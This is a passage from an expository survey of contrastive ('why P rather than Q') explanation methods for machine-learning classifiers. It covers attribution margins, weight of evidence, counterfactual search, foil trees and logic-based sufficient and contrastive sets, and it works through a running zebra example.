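Everything they discard is at right angles to $u$ and therefore adds equally to both scores. We can try this on the zebra classifier by treating the three features as the hidden representation and adding a fourth number, always 1, for the constant. Then $h=(1,1,1,1)$, and for zebra over horse $u=(4,0,0,-1)$. The projection is 3/17 of $u$, or about (0.71, 0, 0, −0.18). Hooves and mane have vanished, and the margin is still 3. The two scores do change, from 6 and 3 to about 2.1 and −0.9. (Jacovi and colleagues write in a footnote that discarding the other directions leaves both scores alone, but this is a slip. Only the difference stays the same.)

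The projection shows what the last layer uses, but not in terms a person would recognize. Jacovi and colleagues therefore remove a word or a concept and measure the change in $p_P/(p_P+p_Q)$, the two-class probability that depends only on the margin.

One of their experiments used a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. Such models are known to rely on a shortcut. They tend to answer "entailment" if all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Removing the information about this overlap lowered the two-class probability of entailment by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when it was "contradiction". So the shortcut mattered almost only for the contrast with "neutral", which an explanation of "Why entailment?" would not have revealed.

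Another model sorted short biographies into 27 professions. Removing information about gender had its largest effect, 0.804, on paralegal versus attorney. In the biographies, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were male. The next largest effect was 0.225, on professor versus teacher. However, the removal technique erases only what a linear test can detect in the final representation, so it can miss a concept that the network used in an earlier layer.

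Jacovi and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes to find the word or pair of words that mattered most, with and without a foil. In the examples they show, the answer without a foil matched one of the contrastive answers, usually the one whose foil was the correct label. They suggest that an ordinary explanation may be a contrastive one with an unstated foil.

A more recent method, from *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026), approximates the hidden representations of many image crops from one class as weighted sums of the same ten patterns, with non-negative weights. A person can guess what each pattern, or "concept", means by looking at crops in which it is strong. The method then uses integrated gradients, starting from zero for every concept, to divide the margin among the ten.

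The main example is beagle versus English foxhound, two breeds that the network often confused. Concept 2 had a strongly negative attribution, so it favored foxhound even though it came from pictures of beagles. Concept 9 was important to the beagle score but much less important to the difference between the two scores. Splitting each attribution into its effects on the two scores showed that the breeds are hard to tell apart because several concepts raised both scores, so their effects partly canceled. With Rhodesian ridgeback as the foil, more of the beagle concepts raised the beagle score while barely affecting the ridgeback score.

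To test whether the rankings reflect what the network does, Visser and colleagues deleted the two top-ranked concepts and measured the change in the margin for 202 pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The margin moved further in the predicted direction than it did when they deleted randomly chosen concepts. The advantage over a ranking by ordinary importance was clearest for concepts that favored the foil. That makes sense, because a concept that raises the score of P can seem to favor P even if it raises the score of Q more.

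The ten concepts only approximate the hidden representation, and Visser and colleagues caution against relying on the exact sizes of the attributions. They trust the order and signs more. Taking the concepts from the target class alone is another limitation. A feature typical of foxhounds but rare in beagles may not be among the ten, so its absence can't appear in the answer.

### Weight of evidence

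With softmax, the margin is also a logarithm of odds, since $s_P-s_Q=\log(p_P/p_Q)$. Bayes' rule splits it in two:

$$\log\frac{p_P}{p_Q}=\log\frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(Q)}+\log\frac{\Pr(x\mid P)}{\Pr(x\mid Q)}.$$

The first term on the right compares how common the two classes are before the input is considered. The second, the weight of evidence, compares how likely the input is if the class is P with how likely it is if the class is Q. A doctor might diagnose flu rather than malaria mostly because malaria is rare where the patient lives, and a patient who hears only about symptoms would misunderstand the reason for the diagnosis.

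Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, built a method on this split. They want an explanation to be contrastive, to have separable parts, to distinguish base rates from evidence, to be as simple as possible, and to say why the model rejected every alternative. Covering every alternative seems to lose the benefit of naming a single Q, so they rule out alternatives in groups. A medical program might first explain why the disease is viral and not bacterial, then narrow it down to a family of viruses, and finally compare the diagnosis with its closest rivals.

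For the striped animal, one could first use hooves and a mane to distinguish zebra and horse from tiger, and then use stripes to distinguish zebra from horse. Or one could begin by distinguishing the striped animals, zebra and tiger, from horse. Both sequences rule out tiger and horse in short stages, but they give the reasons in a different order. Someone has to choose the groups, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues list the choice of contrasts among the open problems.

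The first test used a simple statistical classifier for breast tumors, which already calculates how likely each measurement is for benign and malignant tissue. In one case it predicted "malignant" because the cells' concavity and compactness outweighed the base rate, radius and area, which all counted slightly against that prediction.

Neural networks are harder to explain this way because they provide the total but not the two terms. For instance, nothing in the zebra classifier shows whether the constant of −1 against horse is there because horses are common. To explain a network that reads handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had to train a second model to estimate how likely each patch of an image is for each digit. The accuracy of the explanation therefore depends on the second model. They ran no tests with people.

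### A foil for the next word

A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, one for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Choosing among them involves many decisions, about grammar as well as meaning, and an ordinary attribution does not separate these decisions.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (K. Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model, continued with "barking". Ordinary explanation methods usually give the most weight to the last word, "from". That explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". A contrastive explanation highlights "dog" as the reason for "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

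They applied gradient × input and erasure to the margin. They also adapted the gradient norm, which sums the absolute values of the gradients for a word's embedding. This method has to subtract one class's gradients from the other's before taking absolute values. In the reverse order, the signs would be lost and two large opposite effects would cancel.

One comparison of contrastive and ordinary attributions used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" highly. Averaged over 12 sets of such pairs, for GPT-2 and a similar model, contrastive attributions matched the expected word better than ordinary ones, which didn't always do better than random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the expected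 word and the prediction.

This is good evidence that naming a foil helps isolate one decision from the rest, but weaker evidence that the attributions are faithful, because the test assumes the model relies on the same word a grammarian would. If the model correctly predicted "themselves" for a bad reason, an accurate attribution would score poorly.

Yin and Neubig also grouped 10,000 possible foils by the attributions they produced. When the model's word was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group, because the same parts of the text led the model to prefer "he" to each of them. In cases like this, a person gets nearly the same explanation whichever foil in the group they name.

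### Evidence that acts only through Q

A feature can decide between P and Q while having almost no effect on the score of P. Yin and colleagues demonstrated this by planting a bias in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants labeled as low, medium or high risk of reoffending. They kept only the African-American and white defendants, then changed the labels of about 70% of the African-American defendants labeled "low" to "medium", and about 70% of those labeled "medium" to "high". A small neural network trained on the altered labels could be expected to learn the bias.

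For one African-American defendant whom the network classified as medium risk, changing only the race changed the prediction to low. Yet the attribution of race to "medium" was −0.0175, the smallest in magnitude of the eight features. With "low" as the foil, it was 0.2764, the largest of the eight. This contrastive attribution is the attribution to "medium" minus the attribution to "low", so race must have had an attribution of about −0.294 to "low". Race therefore affected the prediction almost entirely by making "low" less likely, and someone who inspected only the score for "medium" would have judged the model unbiased.

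The pattern also held, though less strongly, in 141 test cases where changing race from African-American to white changed the prediction from "medium" to "low". Race ranked 5.16 on average among the eight features in the ordinary attributions and 2.62 in the contrastive ones. But these cases were selected because race decides between "medium" and "low", so contrasting those two classes was bound to reveal its influence. An auditor who doesn't know where the bias is has to try several foils.

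### When naming Q changes little

Ordinary and contrastive attributions aren't always so different. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) trained nine language models to classify texts. They compared the two kinds of attribution with each other and with the words that people marked as reasons.

With only two classes, positive and negative film reviews, the correlation was above 0.99. The paper's explanation is that the ordinary method already compares one class with its only alternative. Training also makes a high correlation likely, because the usual softmax training changes the last layer's weights for the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, so the weights for one class tend to become the negatives of the other's. If every feature raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, subtracting the scores just doubles the attributions.

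For biographies from five medical professions, the correlation depended on the model:

| Model family | Five medical professions | Eight classes of animals |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

Each range covers three sizes of the model, and a value of 1 would mean the two attributions ranked the words identically. Naming the foil made little difference for RoBERTa but a substantial difference for T5. The two kinds of attribution were more alike when the model was more certain of its prediction, and less alike when the top two classes were close.

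In the human part of the study, annotators marked words in 100 of the medical biographies. Some marked the words that explained why the person was, say, a nurse, while others marked those that explained why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. The contrastive group marked 4 words on average, compared with 8 for the other group. But annotators agreed about as well across the groups as within them, so naming the foil mostly led people to mark fewer of the same words.

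Eberle and colleagues then compared model attributions with the human ones. In most comparisons, contrastive and non-contrastive attributions were almost equally close to the human ones, with agreement scores at most 0.06 apart. They conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively by default. This goes against a common argument for contrastive methods, but it concerns how people justify a label they were given. People may reach their own decisions differently, or want a different kind of explanation from a machine.

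This result also comes from a task with few and fairly distinct classes. A dentist's biography almost always contains words like "dental", which separate dentists from psychologists and all the other classes, so the foil hardly matters. Agreement was lowest for physicians, whose biographies often lack such a word. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that datasets with hundreds of labels, many close in meaning, could give different results.

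## How can the answer be found by changing the input until Q wins?

We can find out what would have made Q win by changing the input until the model predicts Q, then reporting the changes. An attribution divides up a margin but leaves the reader to work this out. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give an example in which a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one at £45,000. Anyone who can run the model can check this explanation by entering the higher income, though it doesn't reveal the model's weights.

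### Reaching the target without going far

Wachter and colleagues find the changed input $x'$ by solving

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the actual input, $f(x')$ is the model's output for the changed input $x'$, and $y'$ is the output the person asked about. The squared term penalizes missing that output, and $d(x,x')$ penalizes moving away from the actual input. The number $\lambda$ is the weight on the squared term. In practice, a program finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

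Suppose the loan model's score is income divided by £10,000, the bank requires 4.5, and each £10,000 of change adds one unit of distance. With $\lambda=1$ the best compromise is an income of £40,000, well short of the £45,000 required. With $\lambda=5$ it is £44,000, and with $\lambda=50$ it is £44,900. Raising $\lambda$ brings the answer closer to the requirement, but it always falls slightly short. This is presumably why Wachter and colleagues, looking for changes that would give certain women a diabetes risk score of 0.5, printed answers that gave 0.51.

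The distance they recommend is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change expensive if the feature hardly varies from person to person and cheap if it varies a lot. The absolute values keep the answer short. If the formula squared the differences, changing two features by half a unit each would cost 0.25 + 0.25, which is less than changing one feature by a whole unit. With absolute values both options cost 1, so spreading the change over many features saves nothing.

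The choice of distance made a large difference in a test on data about law students. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then asked what input changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, an unweighted squared distance changed the grade average to −1.6. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so changing the grade average added little to the distance. The weighted distance left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

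Two of the five students were Black. For both, the search raised their exam score and changed their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. The search didn't change the race of the three white students, but the predictions for them may still have depended on race, because a counterfactual input reveals only some of the features that a prediction depends on.

### Changed inputs that could not exist

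At first the search also gave race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data contain only 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original input.

Useful counterfactual inputs are harder to find for photographs. Researchers who attack image classifiers look for the smallest change to a picture that changes its class, and with a suitable measure of distance, the altered picture is a counterfactual input. These "adversarial" changes are usually tiny, spread over many pixels and almost invisible, so a person learns little from seeing the altered picture. The altered pictures also seem to lie just outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues thought researchers would have to describe that range better before counterfactual inputs could reliably explain image classifiers.

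### Aiming at Q or at anything but P

Suppose distance from the striped animal is the number of features changed. Removing the stripes gives the nearest horse, at a distance of 1. Removing the hooves and mane gives the nearest tiger, at a distance of 2. A search that accepts any class except zebra will therefore always return the horse, so a person who asked "Why zebra, not tiger?" would get an answer about stripes, which count equally for zebra and tiger. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that the foil is only one part of "not P".

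Aiming at Q is also more demanding than making Q beat P. The margin in the previous section involves only two classes, but a counterfactual input for Q must satisfy

$$s_Q(x')>s_k(x')\quad\text{for every class }k\neq Q.$$

An animal with none of the three features scores 1 for horse and 0 for zebra, so horse beats zebra. But it also scores 1 for tiger, so horse only ties for first place.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, treat the target class as a condition that $x'$ must meet instead of as a penalty, so there is no $\lambda$ to adjust. For a linear classifier, the condition is the list of inequalities above, and standard software can find the closest solution or prove that there is none. The penalty search has no such guarantee for a neural network. It can get stuck at an answer that is better than its neighbors but not the best, so Wachter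 and colleagues start it from several random points.

### What is present and what is missing

A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows two terms from medicine for such cases. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the prediction, such as the cough, cold and fever. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features whose absence is necessary for the prediction, such as the sputum and chills.

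They look for a pertinent negative by adding something, $\delta$, to the input. In the notation used here, they minimize

$$c\cdot\max\Big\{s_P(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq P}s_k(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

The first term is P's score minus that of the highest-scoring other class. It falls as the other class gains on P, and stops falling once that class leads by $\kappa$. The two middle terms keep the addition small and confined to few features. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and rebuild it. It is less accurate on inputs unlike those it was trained on, so a large error suggests that the changed input is unrealistic. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms.

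For a handwritten 3, the method found a short horizontal stroke at the top that would have turned the digit into a 5, so the digit is a 3 partly because that stroke is missing. The search, not the user, determined that the foil was 5, because the inner maximum runs over every class except P. Artelt and Hammer write that pertinent negatives always contrast P with one specified class, which is true of their version but not of this objective. To target Q, one would replace the margin in the first term with the highest score among the other classes minus $s_Q$.

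Allowing only additions also means that the striped animal has no pertinent negative, because it already has all three features, even though "Why zebra, not horse?" has a good answer. For a horse with hooves and a mane, the method would find stripes as a pertinent negative, because adding them would make the animal a zebra.

A similar search finds pertinent positives by switching features off while requiring the class to stay the same. For the zebra, stripes and hooves are enough, and so are stripes and a mane. Artelt and Hammer point out that the pertinent positive is empty if the model already predicts P when every feature is off. They also found that a search for the fewest features tends to shrink the values of the features it keeps, so they added a second stage that moves those values back toward the originals.

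### Foil trees

Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, start from a named foil and report conditions instead of a changed input. Their method works for any classifier, because it only needs the classifier's predictions:

1. Take the fact from the model and the foil from the question. If nobody names a foil, use the second most likely class.
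2. Generate or sample inputs, and record which of them the model puts in the foil class.
3. Train a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no tests, to separate the foil from all other classes. Inputs similar to the one in question count for more.
4. Find the leaf (an endpoint of the tree) that contains the input, and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil.
5. Drop the tests that both paths share, merge any remaining tests on the same feature, and report the conditions that lead to the foil.

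Suppose the foil is tiger and the tree tests for stripes, then hooves, then a mane. The striped animal's path is "stripes, hooves", which ends in "not tiger". The path to the tiger leaf is "stripes, no hooves, no mane". Removing stripes, which both paths share, leaves the answer that a tiger would have no hooves and no mane. This is a mechanical version of Lipton's difference condition.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method with four types of classifier on three small datasets, with 4, 9 and 13 features. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average. Average fidelity, measured by how well the tree's foil predictions matched the classifier's on new inputs, was 0.93 (1 is a perfect match). In a related thesis, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning* (2018), Robeer reported an average of 1.19 conditions, compared with 5.37 for explanations without a foil.

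Those lengths are a little flattering. For three of the four classifiers on the diabetes data, the average was 0.98, because the tree sometimes found no difference between fact and foil and so gave no explanation at all. The diabetes data also have only two classes, so naming the foil could not narrow anything down. (The sample dialogue about irises seems to have two species the wrong way round. It tells the user that a *versicolor* would need narrower petals than a *setosa*, but *setosa* is the species with narrow petals.)

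A more basic weakness is that the conditions describe the tree, which only approximates the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that local approximations can answer "what if" questions, provided the user knows where the approximation stops being accurate. Sampling also becomes harder as the number of features grows, because covering the neighborhood of an input takes far more samples. The conditions are easy to check by changing the input as the tree suggests and running the original model on it.

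The nearest leaf isn't always the best one to report, because it may cover only a few inputs or misclassify many of those it covers. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest favoring more accurate leaves, though this would make answers longer, and they left the idea for future work.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

"Because it has stripes" explains why the animal is not a horse, but it is equally true of an animal that the model calls a tiger. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, similarly objects that many popular methods can explain a refused loan in a way that fits an approved one just as well. A separate line of research gives explanations with a logical guarantee.

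Let $\tau$ be the classifier and $a$ the input, with $\tau(a)=P$. A sufficient set is a minimal set of features $X$ such that

$$\forall x:\;\Big(\bigwedge_{j\in X}x_j=a_j\Big)\rightarrow\tau(x)=P.$$

In words, every input that agrees with $a$ on the features in $X$ also gets class P. A contrastive set is a minimal set $Y$ such that

$$\exists x:\;\Big(\bigwedge_{j\notin Y}x_j=a_j\Big)\wedge\tau(x)\neq P.$$

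This means that some input matches $a$ on every feature outside $Y$ but gets a different class. Both definitions come from *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021). Researchers call these sets abductive explanations (AXp) and contrastive explanations (CXp). A set is minimal if no feature can be left out, even if another set has fewer features.

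For the striped animal, we can try letting each combination of features vary while the rest stay as they are.

| Features allowed to change | Possible predictions |
|---|---|
| Stripes | Zebra, horse |
| Hooves | Zebra |
| Mane | Zebra |
| Stripes and hooves | Zebra, horse |
| Stripes and mane | Zebra, horse |
| Hooves and mane | Zebra, tiger |
| All three | Zebra, horse, tiger |

The contrastive sets are the minimal combinations of features that allow another class when they vary: {stripes} and {hooves, mane}. These sets also counted as actual causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. The sufficient sets come from the rows in which only zebra is possible. Zebra remains the only possible class when just the mane varies, so {stripes, hooves} is sufficient. The same is true when just the hooves vary, so {stripes, mane} is also sufficient.

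Each sufficient set contains stripes and either hooves or mane, so it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. This is true of any sufficient set, because if it shared no feature with some contrastive set, we could change the class while keeping the sufficient set's features fixed, and it wouldn't be sufficient. Conversely, if we hold fixed at least one feature from every contrastive set, the remaining features can't include a whole contrastive set, so changing them can't change the class. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set. The same argument works with the two kinds of set swapped, so anyone who has the complete list of one kind can work out the other.

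The lists of sufficient and contrastive sets can differ a lot in length. Cooper and Marques-Silva imagine a bank that lends to a couple if at least one partner earns enough and at least one is young enough. If both partners meet both conditions, there are four sufficient sets, each with one partner's salary and one partner's age, but only two contrastive sets, one with both salaries and one with both ages. If the bank refuses a couple because both are too old, the only sufficient set contains both ages, and each age alone is a contrastive set.

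Under the standard definition, a contrastive set can change the class to anything other than P. To ask about a particular Q, we can replace $\tau(x)\neq P$ with $\tau(x)=Q$. The only contrastive set for horse is then {stripes}, and the only one for tiger is {hooves, mane}. Fewer features are also needed to rule out a single Q. Stripes alone rule out horse, and either hooves or a mane alone rules out tiger. To guarantee zebra, we combine a set that rules out horse with one that rules out tiger, which gives the two sufficient sets again, {stripes, hooves} and {stripes, mane}.

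In these definitions, "every input" includes combinations of feature values that never occur. Cooper and Marques-Silva show how to exclude them, which can change the answer. Suppose doctors may prescribe a drug to anyone with flu who isn't pregnant. If we rule out pregnant men, "Bob has flu and is a man" is a sufficient reason for his prescription, even though sex isn't part of the rule.

A sufficient set also differs from a pertinent positive, which only has to work when the other features are off. For a horse with hooves and a mane, hooves alone are a pertinent positive, since the model calls an animal with only hooves a horse. But they are not a sufficient set, because a hooved animal with stripes is a zebra. (Some researchers relax the guarantee and allow a stated rate of exceptions.)

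### What it costs to compute an explanation

A simple loop finds one sufficient set. It starts with every feature, tries dropping each in turn, and leaves a feature out if the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. For the striped animal, dropping stripes would allow a horse, so they stay. Hooves can be dropped, but the mane then has to stay because stripes alone would allow a tiger. The result is {stripes, mane}. Trying the mane before hooves would have given {stripes, hooves}, so the explanation can depend on the order in which the features happened to be listed.

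The loop needs only one check per feature, but each check can take a lot of computation. With 50 free yes/no features, there are about a quadrillion inputs to consider. For linear classifiers, there is no need to list them all, because it is enough to give each free feature the value that is worst for P. With stripes and mane fixed, the worst case for zebra against tiger is an animal without hooves, and zebra still wins by 1. Zebra beats horse by 3 with or without hooves, so the guarantee holds.

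A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Finding one explanation is tractable for linear classifiers, decision trees, naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier), and monotone classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the score.

For some other classifiers, the difficulty depends on which decision needs explaining. One example is a classifier that approves an application if it satisfies at least one rule from a list, where each rule requires several yes/no conditions. The fixed features guarantee a refusal if they block every rule, which can be checked one rule at a time. Guaranteeing an approval requires showing that at least one rule is satisfied whatever values the free features take, and it may be a different rule each time. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that refusals are tractable to explain for this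 kind of classifier and approvals are not, assuming that P ≠ NP, an unproven but widely believed conjecture in computer science.

The asymmetry can also be reversed. Some classifiers approve an input if its score is above a threshold, and the score has diminishing returns, meaning each feature adds less when more of the others are present. Guaranteeing an approval then means finding the lowest score the free features allow, which is tractable, while guaranteeing a refusal means finding the highest, which is intractable.

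Contrastive sets tend to be smaller than sufficient sets, but they are no more tractable to find. Checking whether the fixed features guarantee P is the same as checking whether the remaining features can change the class, with the answer reversed. Cooper and Marques-Silva prove that a family of classifiers is tractable for one kind of explanation exactly when it is tractable for the other, provided that fixing a feature's value leaves a classifier of the same family.

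Finding more than one explanation takes even more computation. In an election with 101 voters, 60 of whom chose the winner, any 51 of those 60 votes are a sufficient set, and there are about 14.8 billion such sets. A few very different explanations might be more useful than a full list, but finding even two that differ by a required number of features is intractable in general, even for linear classifiers (again assuming P ≠ NP).

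These results describe the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that modern logic solvers regularly handle huge instances of problems that are hard in theory, and that for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, formal explanations were faster to compute than heuristic ones. He is one of the founders of the field, and success with random forests doesn't show that the methods will work for a large neural network.

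### Answering "why P" and "why not Q" together

A contrastive set lists the features to change but not what would make the changed input a Q. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define an explanation that includes both. It has three parts: $\theta$, which belongs to the actual case, $\theta'$, which belongs to the imagined one, and $\chi$, which the two share. Together, $\theta$ and $\chi$ must guarantee P and not Q, while $\theta'$ and $\chi$ must guarantee Q and not P. The three parts should be as short as possible in total, and ties go to the explanation with the longest $\chi$.

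For zebra and horse, one such answer is $\theta$ = stripes, $\theta'$ = no stripes and $\chi$ = hooves: a hooved animal is a zebra if it has stripes and a horse if it doesn't. For zebra and tiger, the shared part $\chi$ is stripes. Hooves are enough to make a striped animal a zebra, but to be a tiger it must have neither hooves nor a mane. Lipton's condition would leave out $\chi$, but then neither $\theta$ nor $\theta'$ would guarantee its class.

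A variant requires $\theta$ and $\chi$ to describe the whole input, which turns the task into finding the smallest change. The two versions can give different answers. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird is large and white, with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing. The smallest change that produces a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. The version that looks for short reasons also gives it a grey wing, because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet", so the resulting seagull is less like the actual bird.

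The framework also covers O-contrasts, which compare two actual inputs, and questions about how two classes differ in general. Most of these problems are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which puts them one level above NP in the standard ranking of hard problems. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem, but checking one here may be hard because the check has to cover every input that fits the explanation. For questions about a single input, Geibinger and colleagues proved $\Sigma_2^p$-completeness only for a simplified version in which the input and each part of the answer are lists of features, and they left the general case open.

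They tried the method on one test input from each of three datasets, using decision trees only three or four tests deep. One input was an iris that the tree classified as *versicolor*, with *virginica* as the foil. The answer was that its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, and that wider petals would have made it a *virginica*. The paper's discussion gives longer petals as the decisive change, but under its own formulas, longer petals alone would leave this flower a *versicolor*. All three examples are small enough to check by hand, so they show that the definitions give sensible answers but not that the method works for larger models.

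### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

When the classifier is a language model, a user can ask it how the text would have to change for it to give the other label. An ordinary search might replace "terrible" with "great" in a film review, run the model on the result, and report the edit only if the label changes. The model's own suggestion hasn't been tested this way. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes how to test it by giving the edited text to the same model in a new conversation and checking whether the label changes. The conversation has to be new because the original label could influence the model's second answer. A model could still pass this test by replacing the whole review with a different one, but that edit would reveal almost nothing about why the original got its label.

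Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested language models of several families and sizes on several datasets. The models sometimes had trouble producing a counterfactual. When they did produce one, their prediction for the edited text often disagreed with their claim about it.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's ability to suggest edits that change its own decision improves mainly with its size. Larger models' edits also targeted more of the evidence that people had marked as reasons for the label. When the prompt used rationales to guide the edits, the edits became smaller and closer to the human reasons but less faithful to the model's own decisions, so judging the explanations by how sensible they looked would have favored the less faithful ones.

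## Why might a partial explanation be better than the complete mathematics of a model?

The complete mathematics of the zebra classifier fits in a small table, so showing all of it does little harm. The most obvious reason to show people only part of a larger model's computation is that nobody could follow the rest.

### Too long to follow

A neural network with a million weights typically does at least a million multiplications for each input. A person doing one per second without a break would need eleven and a half days, or almost 32 years for a billion weights. They would end up with the same class scores the program outputs, and probably no better idea of why, say, a bank refused a loan.

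A network's calculations are hard to follow partly because they are long, but also because most of the intermediate numbers don't stand for anything a loan officer or a doctor has a word for. People can understand the total of a million receipts, even though adding them up takes about as long.

This is a good argument against giving someone the complete mathematics as an explanation, but the mathematics is still valuable. A person with a computer can use it to answer any number of questions about the prediction, including every "Why P not Q?". The argument also doesn't establish which part to give, since ten weights picked at random would be true and short but useless.

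### Which causes people pick

One way to choose what a partial explanation includes is to look at how people explain things to each other. According to Miller, people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite list and treat those as the explanation.

Germund Hesslow argued in 1988 that the cause we cite depends on what we compare the event with, so the choice is not arbitrary. Oxygen and a dropped match both help cause a barn fire, but we cite the match because the barns that didn't burn down had oxygen too. The psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski had made the related proposal in 1986 that people cite the conditions they consider abnormal. Faulty seals explain the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* better than atmospheric oxygen does, because oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, while most shuttles have sound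 seals.

Hilton later argued that explaining is a form of conversation and is subject to the same rules. Speakers should say what is relevant and leave out what the listener already assumes. This is a stronger argument for partial explanations than the one about length, because it implies that a complete explanation can be worse even for a listener with unlimited patience. People expect a speaker to have a reason for mentioning a detail, so a true but needless detail can mislead them, as the dissolving spell does in Gijsbers's example.

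However, people who select causes in this way may not select them well. Miller describes the selection as biased. Suppose a lender's model takes off a lot of points for renting, and nine in ten applicants rent. A program that cited only unusual conditions would leave out renting and perhaps cite a recent change of job instead, even if renting lowered the applicant's score far more. If most people who got loans own their homes, comparing the applicant with them would bring renting back into the explanation. So we have to answer Hesslow's question of what we are comparing with before we look for something abnormal.

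The listener's assumptions are also hard for a program to infer, and its developers may not be much help. Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are not well suited to judge which explanations are useful to everyone else.

### One refusal and three reasons to ask about it

The useful part of an explanation also depends on what the person wants to do with it. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a system's developers ask whether it works as intended, while the people it makes decisions about ask whether it treated them fairly or what they could do differently next time.

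Suppose a lender's model gives one point for every £10,000 of income, subtracts one for each missed payment, and subtracts one if somebody else at the applicant's address has defaulted on a loan. It approves anyone with at least three points. An applicant with an income of £40,000, one missed payment and a flagged address has 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 points, so the lender refuses the loan.

If she wants to contest the decision, the missed payment is the most useful fact to mention, because it may belong to somebody else with the same name. If she wants a different result next year, she needs to know that an income of £50,000 would be enough. An engineer looking for faults would want to know about the address, especially if the software ignores apartment numbers and flags the whole building. All three explanations are true, and changing any one of these facts would raise the score to three.

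A partial explanation can leave out what the person needs to know. If the lender assumes that she wants to change the outcome and mentions only her income, she may work overtime for a year without finding out that the missed payment wasn't hers. Whoever chooses what to explain has to know why the person is asking, or let them ask further questions. Mittelstadt and colleagues favor allowing further questions, and want researchers to develop interactive methods that support a dialogue about a decision and make it easier to contest.

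(In this case the best answer would be the whole formula, since it takes one sentence to state. That is an argument for simple models, which comes up below.)

### A true part or a simple imitation

One alternative to a partial explanation is a simplified version of the whole model. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such a model suits experts who have learned where it fails, but can mislead lay readers.

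They borrow the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between the properties of a scientific model that match the thing it represents, those that don't, and those nobody is sure about yet. An engineer who has tested a simplified model can say which properties belong to each group. An applicant who receives the same model in a letter can't tell, and the word "explanation" suggests that all of it can be trusted.

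An insect example adapted from Miller shows how a common kind of simplified model, one that gives each feature a single weight, can mislead. Suppose I think a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Hearing that it has three wings wouldn't change my mind, since it has probably lost one, but hearing that it has two might persuade me that it is a fly. The effect of a wing depends on how many are missing, and a single weight can't express that. Single weights also can't express a combination of features, such as my calling the creature a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. A reader who sees a small weight for wings will reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that wings hardly matter.

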